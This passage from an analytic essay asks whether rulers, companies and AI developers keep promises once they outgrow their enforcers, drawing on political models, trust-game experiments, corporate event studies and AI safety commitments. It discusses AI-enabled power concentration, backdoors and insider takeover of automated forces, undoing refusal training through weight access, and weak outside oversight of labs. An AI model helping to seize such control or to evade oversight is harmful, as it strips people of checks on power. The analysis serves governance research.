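All of these arrangements depend on an enforcer that the promisor might outgrow. Yet some rulers keep their promises even though they can usually overpower any one of their subjects. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials respect limits on their power when doing so is in their own interest, which depends on how citizens would respond to a violation.

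Suppose a ruler wants to seize farmers' land. He could survive opposition from either the farmers or the merchants, but not from both. If the farmers resist alone, they lose the land and suffer reprisals. They will resist if they expect the merchants to join them. The merchants might join if they think their own property would be next, but the ruler can offer them a share of the land to stay out.

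The two groups need to agree beforehand on which acts everyone should resist. In *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) argue that a constitution can help by creating focal points, conspicuous lines around which citizens can coordinate. It must also lower the stakes of politics, so that no group has too much to lose by obeying the rules. They note that most national constitutions last less than two decades.

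Officials face a similar problem when a ruler orders them to violate people's rights, because each wants to know whether the others will obey. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue in *The Administrative Foundations of the Rule of Law* that well-publicised human rights laws can limit a government by changing what officials expect of one another. If enough of them expect their colleagues to refuse the order, the law can restrain the government without a police force stronger than the government.

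*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) shows why a leader might want supporters who can depose him. In the model, leaders fight for control of an island that brings its ruler an income. They need captains to win battles, and the captains want to be paid afterwards for fighting. But once a leader has won, he doesn't need his captains until the next challenger arrives, and they know he will be tempted to keep the money.

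Myerson compares what happens when captains can punish a leader in different ways:

- Under an absolute leader, the captains don't communicate. Only a captain whom the leader cheats withdraws his support.
- In a weak court, the captains hear about any cheating and all abandon the leader, but he keeps ruling until the next challenger arrives.
- In a strong court, a general loss of confidence brings on a challenge at once, and the leader falls.

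In his numerical example, the island yields 90 a year, each battle costs a captain 5, and a challenger arrives every five years on average. With strong courts, leaders each end up with 30 captains and pay them 75 of the 90. Against a rival with 30 captains, a leader with a weak court can recruit nobody, because captains won't believe his promise. Cheating them all would let him keep the whole income until the next challenge, which is worth 360 to him, while keeping faith with 30 of them is worth only 100. Under a strong court, cheating is worth nothing, so 100 is enough to keep him honest.

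An absolute leader does worst. He can raise a credible force only against rivals with up to about 12 captains, compared with about 16 for a leader with a weak court. A leader who wants to win therefore has good reason to give his supporters the power to remove him.

Modern dictatorships may follow a similar logic. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain autocrats only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers. A council that only advises would not constrain an autocrat.

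However, the bargain in Myerson's model is between a leader and his active supporters. Captains who are paid on time have no particular reason to object when the leader breaks a promise to peasants or a foreign state. They protect outsiders only if they have some interest in doing so.

### If a ruler no longer needs people

Weingast's citizens and Myerson's captains can restrain a stronger ruler because he needs something from them. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, a survey of the economic approach to constitutions, similarly holds that a self-enforcing constitution must reflect an exchange that benefits both the ruler and the citizens. AI could leave citizens with little to offer the ruler in such an exchange.

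Forethought warns that AI workers could end a ruler's dependence on soldiers and officials who might refuse his orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes another check that automation would weaken. If a government badly harms the people from whom it recruits soldiers and police, they may revolt or refuse to defend it against a revolt. AI surveillance might also let a government predict protests and shut them down before they put pressure on it.

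Weingast's mechanism would then fail in two stages. First, surveillance could stop the farmers from finding out whether the merchants would support them, even while the two groups together were still strong enough to win. Then, once automated forces could defeat both groups together, even a perfectly clear constitution whose meaning everyone agreed on would protect neither group.

AI could undermine Myerson's mechanism in three ways. If machines loyal to the leader do the fighting, his captains can no longer bring him down at once, so a strong court becomes a weak one. If AI also deters challengers, a weak court has almost no battles in which to abandon him. In Myerson's formula, if a challenger comes every thousand years instead of every five, a weak court can help a leader only against rivals with about 2 captains, down from 16. And a leader who can win with machines doesn't need to recruit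 captains, so he has no reason to set up a court.

Governments also need people for their taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for a tax on AI use, predicts that states that get most of their revenue from AI capital will lose their incentive to look after citizens, as it says oil-rich states have done. The comparison is useful but overstated. The paper wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend a good deal of their oil revenue on their people. A government funded by oil can still look after its citizens, but they can't cut off its income if it mistreats them.

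*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) offers a partial counterargument. A ruler who automates his administration comes to depend on the systems that select and summarise what he hears, so effective control may pass to them. The paper's example is an automated system that raised debts against welfare recipients. The system treated the debts as correct by default, and recipients found them almost impossible to contest. Cabinet remained insulated from the harm until its scale forced a royal commission.

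This is a real form of dependence, but it doesn't restrain the ruler as soldiers or captains could, because the debt system never refused an order. It helped ministers persist with a policy that, according to the paper, a human bureaucracy would have abandoned much earlier because of complaints.

AI systems might refuse orders if their developers trained them to. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

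If this training worked reliably, it could restrain a ruler better than human soldiers do. Soldiers have to guess whether their comrades will disobey, while thousands of copies of one model would probably all respond the same way. But whoever can retrain the model can also remove the refusal from every copy, so the refusal can bind a ruler only if he doesn't control the training. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the usual training to refuse requests. A critic in Lawfare objects that a constitution normally limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's document isn't designed to do this.

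Some people would still have power over an automated army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists insiders' hidden instructions, backdoors and cyberattacks among the ways someone might take one over. The few engineers able to do this could become a strong court in Myerson's sense. But they would have more reason to bargain for themselves than for the public, and the ruler would have strong reason to replace them with AI too. In Myerson's model, a leader benefits from accepting a strong court just before a battle, when he still needs captains. Similarly, anyone who hopes to restrain a holder of decisive AI capability would have to secure control over something the holder will continue to need, and do so while the holder still needs their help.

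## Laboratory experiments with escrow, deposits and promises

The models so far assume that a promisor weighs the penalty for breaking its word against the gain, and that others predict its choice and decide whether to trust it on that basis. Economists have tested this by having students play trust games for money. The experimenters set the gain from breach, so they can see whether a hostage of a given size is enough.

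### A deposit larger than the gain

Bracht and Feltovich (2007), in *Efficiency in the trust game*, added an escrow stage to the trust game. An investor has 2 points, which she can keep or hand to a promisor. If she hands them over, they grow to 8, and the promisor either splits the 8 evenly or keeps them all, which earns him 4 points more. Before the investor decides, the promisor can put points into escrow. He loses the escrowed points only if she invests and he keeps all 8, and nobody receives the points he loses.

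A deposit of 6 exceeds the gain of 4, so it should make the promisor honest and the investor willing to trust him. A deposit of 3 should change nothing. Some promisors could choose between 0 and 3, and others between 0, 3 and 6. In two further versions a computer imposed the amount, and a control group had no escrow. The 288 subjects, mostly undergraduates at University College London and Exeter University, played five rounds without escrow and then ten rounds of their assigned version, with a new partner in each of the ten. They earned about £10 each. These are the results from the last ten rounds:

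| Deposit | Rounds in which the investor invested | Investments that the promisor then split |
|---|---|---|
| No escrow available | 40% | 41% |
| 3, chosen, where 3 was the maximum | 59% | 39% |
| 3, imposed, where 3 was the maximum | 59% | 43% |
| 6, chosen | 92% | 97% |
| 6, imposed | 100% | 95% |

Promisors who could deposit 6 did so in 76% of rounds. When they did, the pairs achieved about 90% of the available joint gain, compared with 40% in the control group. In the remaining rounds they deposited 3 or nothing, and investors invested only 23% of the time after a deposit of 3 and 12% of the time after no deposit. When 3 was the most a promisor could deposit, investors invested after 59% of such deposits. Investors apparently judged a deposit partly by how much more the promisor could have deposited.

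Even with the high deposit, promisors kept the proceeds of 10 of the 278 investments (3.6%), although this left them with 2 points instead of 4. That breach rate hardly matters when an investor has 2 points at risk, but it would matter a great deal in Patell and Guest's game of restraint, where a rival that stands to lose a hundred times as much from domination as from war attacks if the risk is above 1%.

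Other experiments have found weaker effects. Bracht and Feltovich describe one by Andreoni and Varian in which players could offer to pay their opponents for cooperating. Even when the payment was large enough to make cooperation the better choice, only about 70% of players cooperated. They also describe a game by Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters that is closer to politics, in which a "dictator" taxes the proceeds of a "peasant's" investment. Both players earned much more when the dictator had to set the tax before the peasant invested.

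### Volunteered and imposed penalties

In the escrow experiment it made little difference whether the promisor chose the deposit or the computer imposed it, but Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, found that the choice mattered a lot for companies trying to recover from a scandal. In their first study, participants read a real newspaper article about an incident at a well-known maker of musical instruments. They then read that the company had accepted monitoring, with penalties for any future dishonesty. Some were told that the company had volunteered this, others that it had agreed after stakeholders demanded it. Volunteering made the company seem more trustworthy, but giving in to the demand did not. A third study found that a voluntary offer also affected how people acted when their own interests were at stake.

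The two results are compatible. Players in the escrow game could see that a deposit of 6 was larger than a gain of 4, so they didn't have to guess the promisor's motives. People reading about a company usually can't make that comparison, but a voluntary offer gives them at least some evidence of good intentions. An AI company that wants public trust therefore has a reason to propose penalties before a regulator does, though who proposed them won't matter if the company's leaders later change their minds.

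Nakayachi and Watabe also cite a study by Paul Slovic of what would raise trust in a nuclear power plant. The only event that made a substantial difference was giving a board of local citizens and environmentalists the legal authority to shut the plant down.

### Deposits and gifts that don't bind

In the escrow experiment, when promisors could deposit at most 3 points, investors were more likely to trust a promisor who deposited all 3 than investors in the control group were to trust theirs, but the promisors were no more honest. Investors need at least half of promisors to split to break even, and only 39% did after a voluntary deposit of 3, so investors got back an average of about 1.6 points for the 2 they put in. They learned from this and invested less as the rounds went on. Among promisors who could deposit at most 3, splitting fell from about 50% to zero by the last round.

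*Does giving a deposit increase trust and trustworthiness?* (Servátka, Tucker and Vadovič 2009) is about a deposit that the promisor hands over for good. Two players at a New Zealand university each started with $10. The first player could send any part of her $10 to the second, the experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the second player decided how much to return. Before this, the second player could give the first his entire $10, which she kept whatever happened afterwards.

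Of 34 promisors, 26 gave the deposit. Players who received it sent an average of $7.31, compared with $4.73 in a control group whose first players started with $20 and whose second players started with nothing. But the promisors did not return more after giving a deposit. The average return was $3.58, and at least half returned nothing. Promisors lost the deposit whether or not they returned money, so it was a sunk cost like those in Patell and Guest's model.

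Much smaller gifts can have a similar effect. In *Pledging one's trustworthiness through gifts* (Danese and Mittone, 2022), promisors could send a token, such as an eraser, a sweet or a Monopoly banknote, before a trust game. Among strangers, players who received a token sent significantly more money, but promisors who had sent one did not reliably return more. In about a third of cases, the promisor seems to have used the token as bait. Pairs who played together for all 20 rounds did about equally well with and without tokens, because they could judge each other by past behaviour. This supports the idea that reputation can serve as a bond, but the laboratory conditions were favourable, because the computer reassigned the roles at random in every round and a promisor who cheated would soon need his partner's trust or have to trust her.

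Experiments on hostages help explain why a deposit that doesn't bind can still win trust. In *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, Raub and Keren (1993) tested a model of hostage posting and found support for both its equilibrium predictions and maximin strategies, in which a player chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Their companion paper, *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993), applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players can gain by cheating the other. Raub later concluded from these and other experiments that hostages have a strong effect on trust and cooperation when they compensate the victim of a breach.

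A cautious player may therefore trust a promisor because the deposit limits her losses, even if he has no more reason to be honest. This was sensible in the New Zealand experiment, where the $10 deposit covered the most she could send. A state that fears domination can't protect itself this way, because whoever dominated it could also take back the compensation.

### Promises that the promisor can refuse to honour

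Bracht and Feltovich describe a 2005 experiment in which the economist James Andreoni tested a promise in the form of a satisfaction guarantee. An investor who disliked the promisor's decision could cancel the deal and restore the payoffs both would have had without any investment. In one version every promisor had to give this guarantee, and in another it was optional. In a third, a promisor could offer the guarantee and then refuse to honour it, which made it a bare promise.

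Investment and returns were highest with binding guarantees, whether compulsory or voluntary. Servátka and colleagues report that only 17% of promisors honoured a non-binding guarantee and that people trusted it much less than a binding one. Bracht and Feltovich, however, report that investment and returns were still high after a non-binding offer, though lower than after a binding one.

Both accounts could be right. Some promisors who offered a guarantee may have returned enough at the start that nobody asked for a refund, while most of those who faced a request refused it. In that case, others can learn something about the average promisor from a bare promise, but it gives them little protection against those who cheat.

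Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles the case of a promisor that has outgrown its enforcer. The guarantee offered the same refund in each version, and the important difference was whether the promisor could refuse to pay. However, promisors in the third version knew from the start that they could refuse. A promisor whose power grows later might have made its promise sincerely, while others could still enforce it.

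### How people judge a state's assurances

Political scientists have used surveys to study promises between states. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked 1,028 Americans in 2018 to imagine a crisis seven years in the future, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan and says it looks forward to peaceful relations. The researchers varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam.

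Respondents rated how likely China was to leave American forces alone if the United States gave way. On a five-point scale, Chinese military superiority lowered their confidence by about 0.2 points, while a record of keeping the earlier deal raised it by about 0.3. So people trust a stronger promisor less, and past restraint can partly make up for this. The survey found no sign that a good record helps less when China is stronger, but the estimate is imprecise. The survey also concerns superiority in one region, which is far short of decisive AI capability.

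Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, points out that the version of China that broke its word in this survey also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression. Takei's own experiment kept the behaviour the same. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan would announce a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Some also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

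Learning of the broken commitment lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale. The share of respondents who said they were likely to believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, average belief fell only from 3.07 to 2.91, and the five-percentage-point drop in the share of believers was not statistically significant. If this pattern is general, a country that breaks a promise will lose less credibility with its allies than with other countries.

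It is also unclear how much this loss of belief would harm a state. Respondents who learned of the broken commitment were not significantly less willing to work with the Chinese or Japanese government. Takei measured the damage to a state that had already broken its word, which does not show whether the prospect of that damage makes an assurance believable.

The evidence on domestic audience costs is mixed. Surveys by Levy and colleagues and by Quek found that people disapprove of leaders who break commitments to peace or to staying out of a conflict. But Takei and Paolino did not find this effect when they repeated the study by Levy and colleagues.

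### What carries over to AI

The fixed gain from breaking a promise is probably a more serious problem with the laboratory evidence than the small stakes. Bracht and Feltovich note that trust games have given similar results with stakes as high as two weeks' income. But a promisor in their experiment knew before making his deposit that a breach would gain him 4 points. If a promisor grows more powerful after making its deposit, the gain from a breach may come to exceed the deposit.

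The subjects were also individuals who made a promise and decided whether to keep it within a few minutes. Companies and governments can change leaders between making a promise and having to keep it, which is the type shift problem. However, Cebul and colleagues cite research suggesting that political elites are more patient than the general public and better at thinking ahead. Elites may therefore respond more reliably to a sufficient penalty, but they may also notice sooner when a penalty has become too small.

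The escrow experiment also had a nearly perfect enforcer. The computer detected every breach, always collected the forfeit, never punished anyone who kept their promise and couldn't be bribed. The experiment therefore tested only whether the penalty was large enough.

The low deposit gives a rough idea of what a less reliable enforcer might achieve. A deposit of 6 that the enforcer collects only half the time costs a dishonest promisor 3 on average. If people treat that risk like a certain loss of 3, the share of promisors who split would fall from 97% to around 40%, and investors might take several rounds to notice.

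None of these experiments let the promisor use his gains to defeat the enforcer. Experimenters could easily add this to the escrow game by letting him pay 1 point to cancel the forfeit. He would then end up with 7 points by keeping the proceeds and 4 by splitting them, so a purely self-interested promisor would break his promise despite his 6-point deposit.

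## Company records: what broken promises cost firms and how AI companies keep theirs

The experimenters in these games fixed the penalty for a breach in advance. When a real company breaks a promise, its customers, lenders and investors each decide how to respond, so the cost is known only afterwards. If the company is publicly traded, economists can estimate that cost with a method called an event study.

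Economists first work out how a company's shares usually move with the market. Suppose they normally rise and fall by the same percentage. On the day a regulator announces the company's misconduct, the market rises by 1% and the shares fall by 4%. The news has cost shareholders about 5%, or £50 million if the company was worth £1 billion. A fine of £4 million and compensation of £6 million would explain £10 million of that. Economists attribute the other £40 million to lost reputation, because investors apparently expect customers to buy less or lenders to charge more.

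### What misconduct costs

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied all 585 firms that US federal authorities pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Calculating what misreporting cost a firm also requires subtracting the market value that the false figures had added. If they raised the firm's value from $150 million to $165 million, losing that $15 million only corrects a mistake.

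For the 384 firms with enough data, share prices fell by an average of 38% over the days when news of the misconduct came out. The combined loss was $152.5 billion. The correction of inflated prices accounted for 24.5% of this, fines and class-action settlements for 8.8%, and lost reputation for the remaining two-thirds, about seven and a half times as much as the legal penalties.

That estimate includes some costs that have little to do with trust, such as new financial controls and the time managers spend on the investigation. But it also omits part of the losses of about half of the 384 firms, which failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended. Karpoff and colleagues think they have underestimated the total.

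They measured H, the penalty for firms that got caught, but not p, the probability of getting caught. Nobody knows how many other firms misreported and weren't caught. The law also did a lot to make reputation effective here, because the firms had a legal duty to keep accurate books and federal investigators could look into those that didn't.

The losses in the American cases are hard to measure because the news leaked out over several years. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoids this problem by using British cases. Between 2001 and 2011, the UK's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange usually kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. The study excluded cases with leaks, unclear compensation or other confusing news, which left 40.

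Over the three days around the announcement, shares fell by an average of 1.68% more than market movements would predict. Fines explained 0.15 percentage points of this and compensation another 0.12, leaving 1.41 for reputation, about nine times the fines. The paper's conclusion describes the total loss as nine times the fines and compensation together, but by its own figures the total loss is about six times that sum and the reputational part about five times.

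### Harm to people who don't trade with the firm

The average combines two groups of cases with very different results. In 26 cases, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products, and its shares fell by 2.62% on average. In the other 14, the company had harmed people who did not trade with it, as when a bank neglected its checks for money laundering. Shares in this second group rose by 0.24% on average, a change too small to distinguish from chance, although the average fine was larger.

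This fits the theory that reputation acts as a bond, in which a firm that cheats loses future business. A customer who learns that a bank has mis-sold mortgages has reason to fear the same treatment. If he learns that it has been careless about money laundering, he may disapprove, but his own account is as safe as before. However, there are only 14 cases, and the margin of error includes an average loss of about 2%.

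Research on pollution supports the same conclusion. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so damage to reputation explained little or none of the loss. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis, extended it to more recent cases, and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. They also found that legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market value, which is a mild, everyday version of the power shift problem.

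Some researchers do find that investors care about harm to outsiders. Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, examined environmental news about US listed companies from 1980 to 2009 and found that share prices dropped significantly after reports of irresponsible behaviour. But investors may have been reacting to expected fines rather than damage to the companies' reputations.

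The effect can also be very small. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026), in *Signalling ESG Misconduct*, studied 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct at 2,309 US companies. Share prices fell by an average of between 0.08% and 0.12%, or roughly $10 million for a company worth $10 billion. Prices fell further when the incident was severe or when an influential outlet reported it. Environmental news had a statistically significant effect only when the incident was severe.

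The best evidence that harming outsiders can cost a company money comes from sales. In *ESG News, Future Cash Flows, and Firm Value*, Yao describes research with three colleagues on how financial analysts respond to news of such harm. Analysts cut their profit forecasts for up to three years ahead, mainly because they expected lower sales, and they made larger cuts for companies that sell to consumers. Actual sales then fell. So a company can lose sales by harming outsiders if its customers care enough about those people to shop elsewhere.

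A promise not to abuse decisive AI capability mostly protects outsiders, such as rival states and citizens who may never have bought anything from the developer. Customers might benefit from a breach if it brings them a better product sooner. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against third parties, since the market won't punish them. That advice is reasonable for banks, but it assumes the regulator can collect the penalties.

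### Bonds for restoring mined land

A company can't lose more than it is worth, so neither fines nor lost reputation will deter it from a breach that would earn it more than that. It may also have nothing left by the time it has to pay. US coal mining is a useful test of bonds because regulators there have required them for decades. Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, a company must post a bond to back its promise to restore the land before it gets a permit. The regulator sets the bond at what it would cost the government to do the work, and releases it in stages as the company regrades and replants the site.

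Most mining companies use a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay the regulator if the company fails to restore the land. Because the insurer's own money is at stake, it checks the company's finances, charges a fee and may also demand collateral. But the Act also allows states to accept a self-bond from a company that looks financially healthy. The company then backs its promise to restore the land only with its own promise to pay, without an insurer or collateral.

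Coal prices fell, and three of the largest coal companies went bankrupt within nine months: Alpha Natural Resources in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Together they had well over $2 billion in self-bonds. Wyoming had decided in May 2015 that Alpha no longer qualified for self-bonding, but Alpha filed for bankruptcy before it had to replace its self-bonds.

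Wyoming let the companies keep mining and settled for high-priority claims in their bankruptcies. It could have tried to close the mines, but that would have eliminated jobs and cut off the income that might eventually pay for restoration. The state got a claim of $61 million for Alpha's $411 million in self-bonds and one of $75 million for Arch's $486 million, or about 15% of the bonded amount in each case.

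Arch and Peabody replaced their self-bonds with other security when they came out of bankruptcy, and the new owner of Alpha's Wyoming mines replaced the self-bonds on those mines too. The federal mining regulator advised states in 2016 to be wary of self-bonds, then withdrew the advice the next year under a new administration. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonding. Wyoming tightened its own rules in 2019.

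Surety bonds have limits too, because a bond can be so large that the enforcer is afraid to collect it. In 2020 West Virginia's regulator asked a court to appoint a receiver for ERP Environmental Fund, which had taken over mines from another bankrupt coal company. The regulator warned that revoking all of ERP's permits and claiming the bonds could bankrupt ERP's main surety and overwhelm the state's restoration fund.

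These companies had become weaker than anyone expected, while the concern with AI is that the promisor becomes much stronger. A self-bond fails in both cases, because it works only if the promisor can pay at the time of the breach and can still be forced to.

A surety solves only the first problem. After paying the victims, it normally tries to recover the money from the company that broke its promise. If that company is too powerful to sue, the surety bears the loss instead of the company. To deter such a company, someone else would have to hold the company's own property and be able to keep it.

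### The White House commitments

AI companies have posted no comparable bond for their safety promises. In 2023, fifteen of them made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the companies had published about their compliance by the end of 2024.

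They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point only if it had published enough evidence to justify a yes. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

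A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they did, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. High scores can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave companies full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio if they made no models that produce either. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the commitments had changed what the companies did.

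This uncertainty seriously weakens a promise backed by reputation. If careful outsiders who have read hundreds of documents can't distinguish a broken promise from an undocumented one, customers can't either, and p is close to zero. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House created no way to monitor compliance and much of the wording was vague. They recommend precise commitments tailored to each company's work, with a public progress report after about six months.

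### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's pledge to pause was more specific, and its withdrawal attracted far more attention. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In a later version, the company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

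GovAI points out that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception considerably by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

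Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
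- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

The first of these is unusually relevant to decisive AI capability, because it applies when Anthropic is far ahead and restraint would weaken its competitive position least. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead, how large that lead is and whether the case for safety is strong enough. It can also change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting a trust that helps govern the company. It must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic published three more versions between April and the end of May 2026.

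Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it could not make a convincing public case for action. Governments had moved slowly. One company alone might be unable to put some of the strictest security measures in place. And if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger a pause.

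Anthropic had kept the easier parts of its promise. In May 2025 it introduced stronger safeguards against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons, at what it calls a reasonable cost. It then dropped its pledge to pause, before the situation it was worried about had arisen. The theory's inequality predicts this behavior from a promisor that has only its reputation at stake. According to Semafor, a board member contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had himself tied to a mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and he relied on his crew to refuse to untie him. Anthropic had no outside enforcer to hold it to its pledge in this way.

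Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI blog, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. GovAI's analysts argue more narrowly that a real pause would have been a credible warning that could have moved governments to act, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying a release won't have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

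Still, their view ended up more favourable than it began, because they prefer an honest statement to a commitment nobody would follow. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If other informed observers agreed, Anthropic had less credibility to lose than one would think from the headlines.

The Wall Street Journal's headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", which Mowshowitz considers oversimplified but not wrong. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The change was easy to detect because Anthropic announced it and the press reported it.

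No one has published an estimate of what this has cost Anthropic. Its shares did not trade publicly when it changed the policy, so an event study is impossible. Sales figures would also be hard to interpret, because the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products around the same time, for a different reason.

The research on third parties suggests that the commercial cost was probably small. The pledge protected the public, while a pause would have hurt the customers waiting for better models and the investors paying for them. These customers and investors had the most power to punish Anthropic financially, and they may have been relieved. Employees may be an exception, since some presumably joined because of promises like this one, but nobody has measured their reaction either.

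### What outside reviewers can see

Reputation is more likely to hold a company to its promises if independent people can see what the company does. Anthropic's new policy requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model above the two-years-in-one threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and publish their own assessment, including whether they agree with the omissions. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company.

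Anthropic will ask these reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. About once a year, another outside review will check whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound.

But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the omissions are important, so it largely controls when a risk report must be reviewed. When it published the policy in February 2026, Anthropic said its current models did not yet require a review, although it was already running trials.

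GovAI objects that the system still relies mostly on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations do this kind of review. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could promise to work with such organisations, which would encourage people to set them up.

An evaluator working inside a company, with an employee's access, could notice that the company had ignored its own safety policy, which Wang and colleagues could never have seen from published documents. The risk of exposure might also discourage the company from breaking the policy. The evaluator would have to be free to publish promptly, because a delay of a few months could matter a great deal if AI is improving quickly.

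Comparing METR to bank examiners makes oversight of the companies look stronger than it is. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can fine it or restrict its business. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can respond to a breach only by publishing its findings. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission may also hesitate to criticise it harshly. Working with both companies gives METR some protection, since it has a reputation for candour to preserve and would still have access to one company if the other ended it. But if METR did report a serious breach, someone else would have to penalise the company.

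## Charity regulators and the agreement that binds OpenAI

Two state attorneys general could act as external enforcers for OpenAI because it began as a charity. Unlike an ordinary company, a charity has no owners who can change its purpose and keep its profits. Its founders write its purpose into a certificate of incorporation, and its directors must use everything it owns for that purpose. They may sell an asset for a fair price, but they must put the proceeds towards the same purpose. If the purpose becomes impossible, a court can redirect the assets to a similar one. Directors who want to turn a charity's work into a business must therefore leave the value of that work with a charity.

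### How attorneys general protect charitable assets

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous and too loosely defined to go to court themselves. The mission of OpenAI's nonprofit is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in this case means everyone. Directors and some donors can also sue in certain circumstances, and Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, brought his own suit.

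Suppose a charity's directors plan to sell a laboratory worth $100 million to a company they own, for $60 million. If the attorney general learns of the plan in time, she can ask a court to block the sale. After the sale, she can ask the court to make the directors repay the $40 million shortfall, to remove them, or to reverse the sale. Reversing it gets harder with time, because the buyer may rebuild the laboratory, borrow against it or sell it to someone who didn't know about the problem.

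Unlike a fine, removing directors doesn't have to outweigh the gain from a breach, because it takes the decision away from them. It also helps with the type shift problem, since an attorney general can act against directors who abandon the mission, whatever their predecessors intended. But it only works while the people who run the AI still obey the directors.

Regulators can help win large sums for charity when a nonprofit becomes a for-profit, as happened in California in the 1990s. In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold some of the shares to investors. Blue Cross said this was not a conversion, so it owed nothing to charity. Consumer groups and legislators objected, and the state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans at the time, pressed for the value of the whole business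 to go to charity. When Blue Cross completed its conversion in 1996, two new health foundations received a total of about $3 billion.

The department could insist on this because Blue Cross still needed its approval. The settlement saved the charity's wealth for the public, but it did not leave a charity in charge of the insurer. In OpenAI's case, the attorneys general tried to do both.

### Few people do this work

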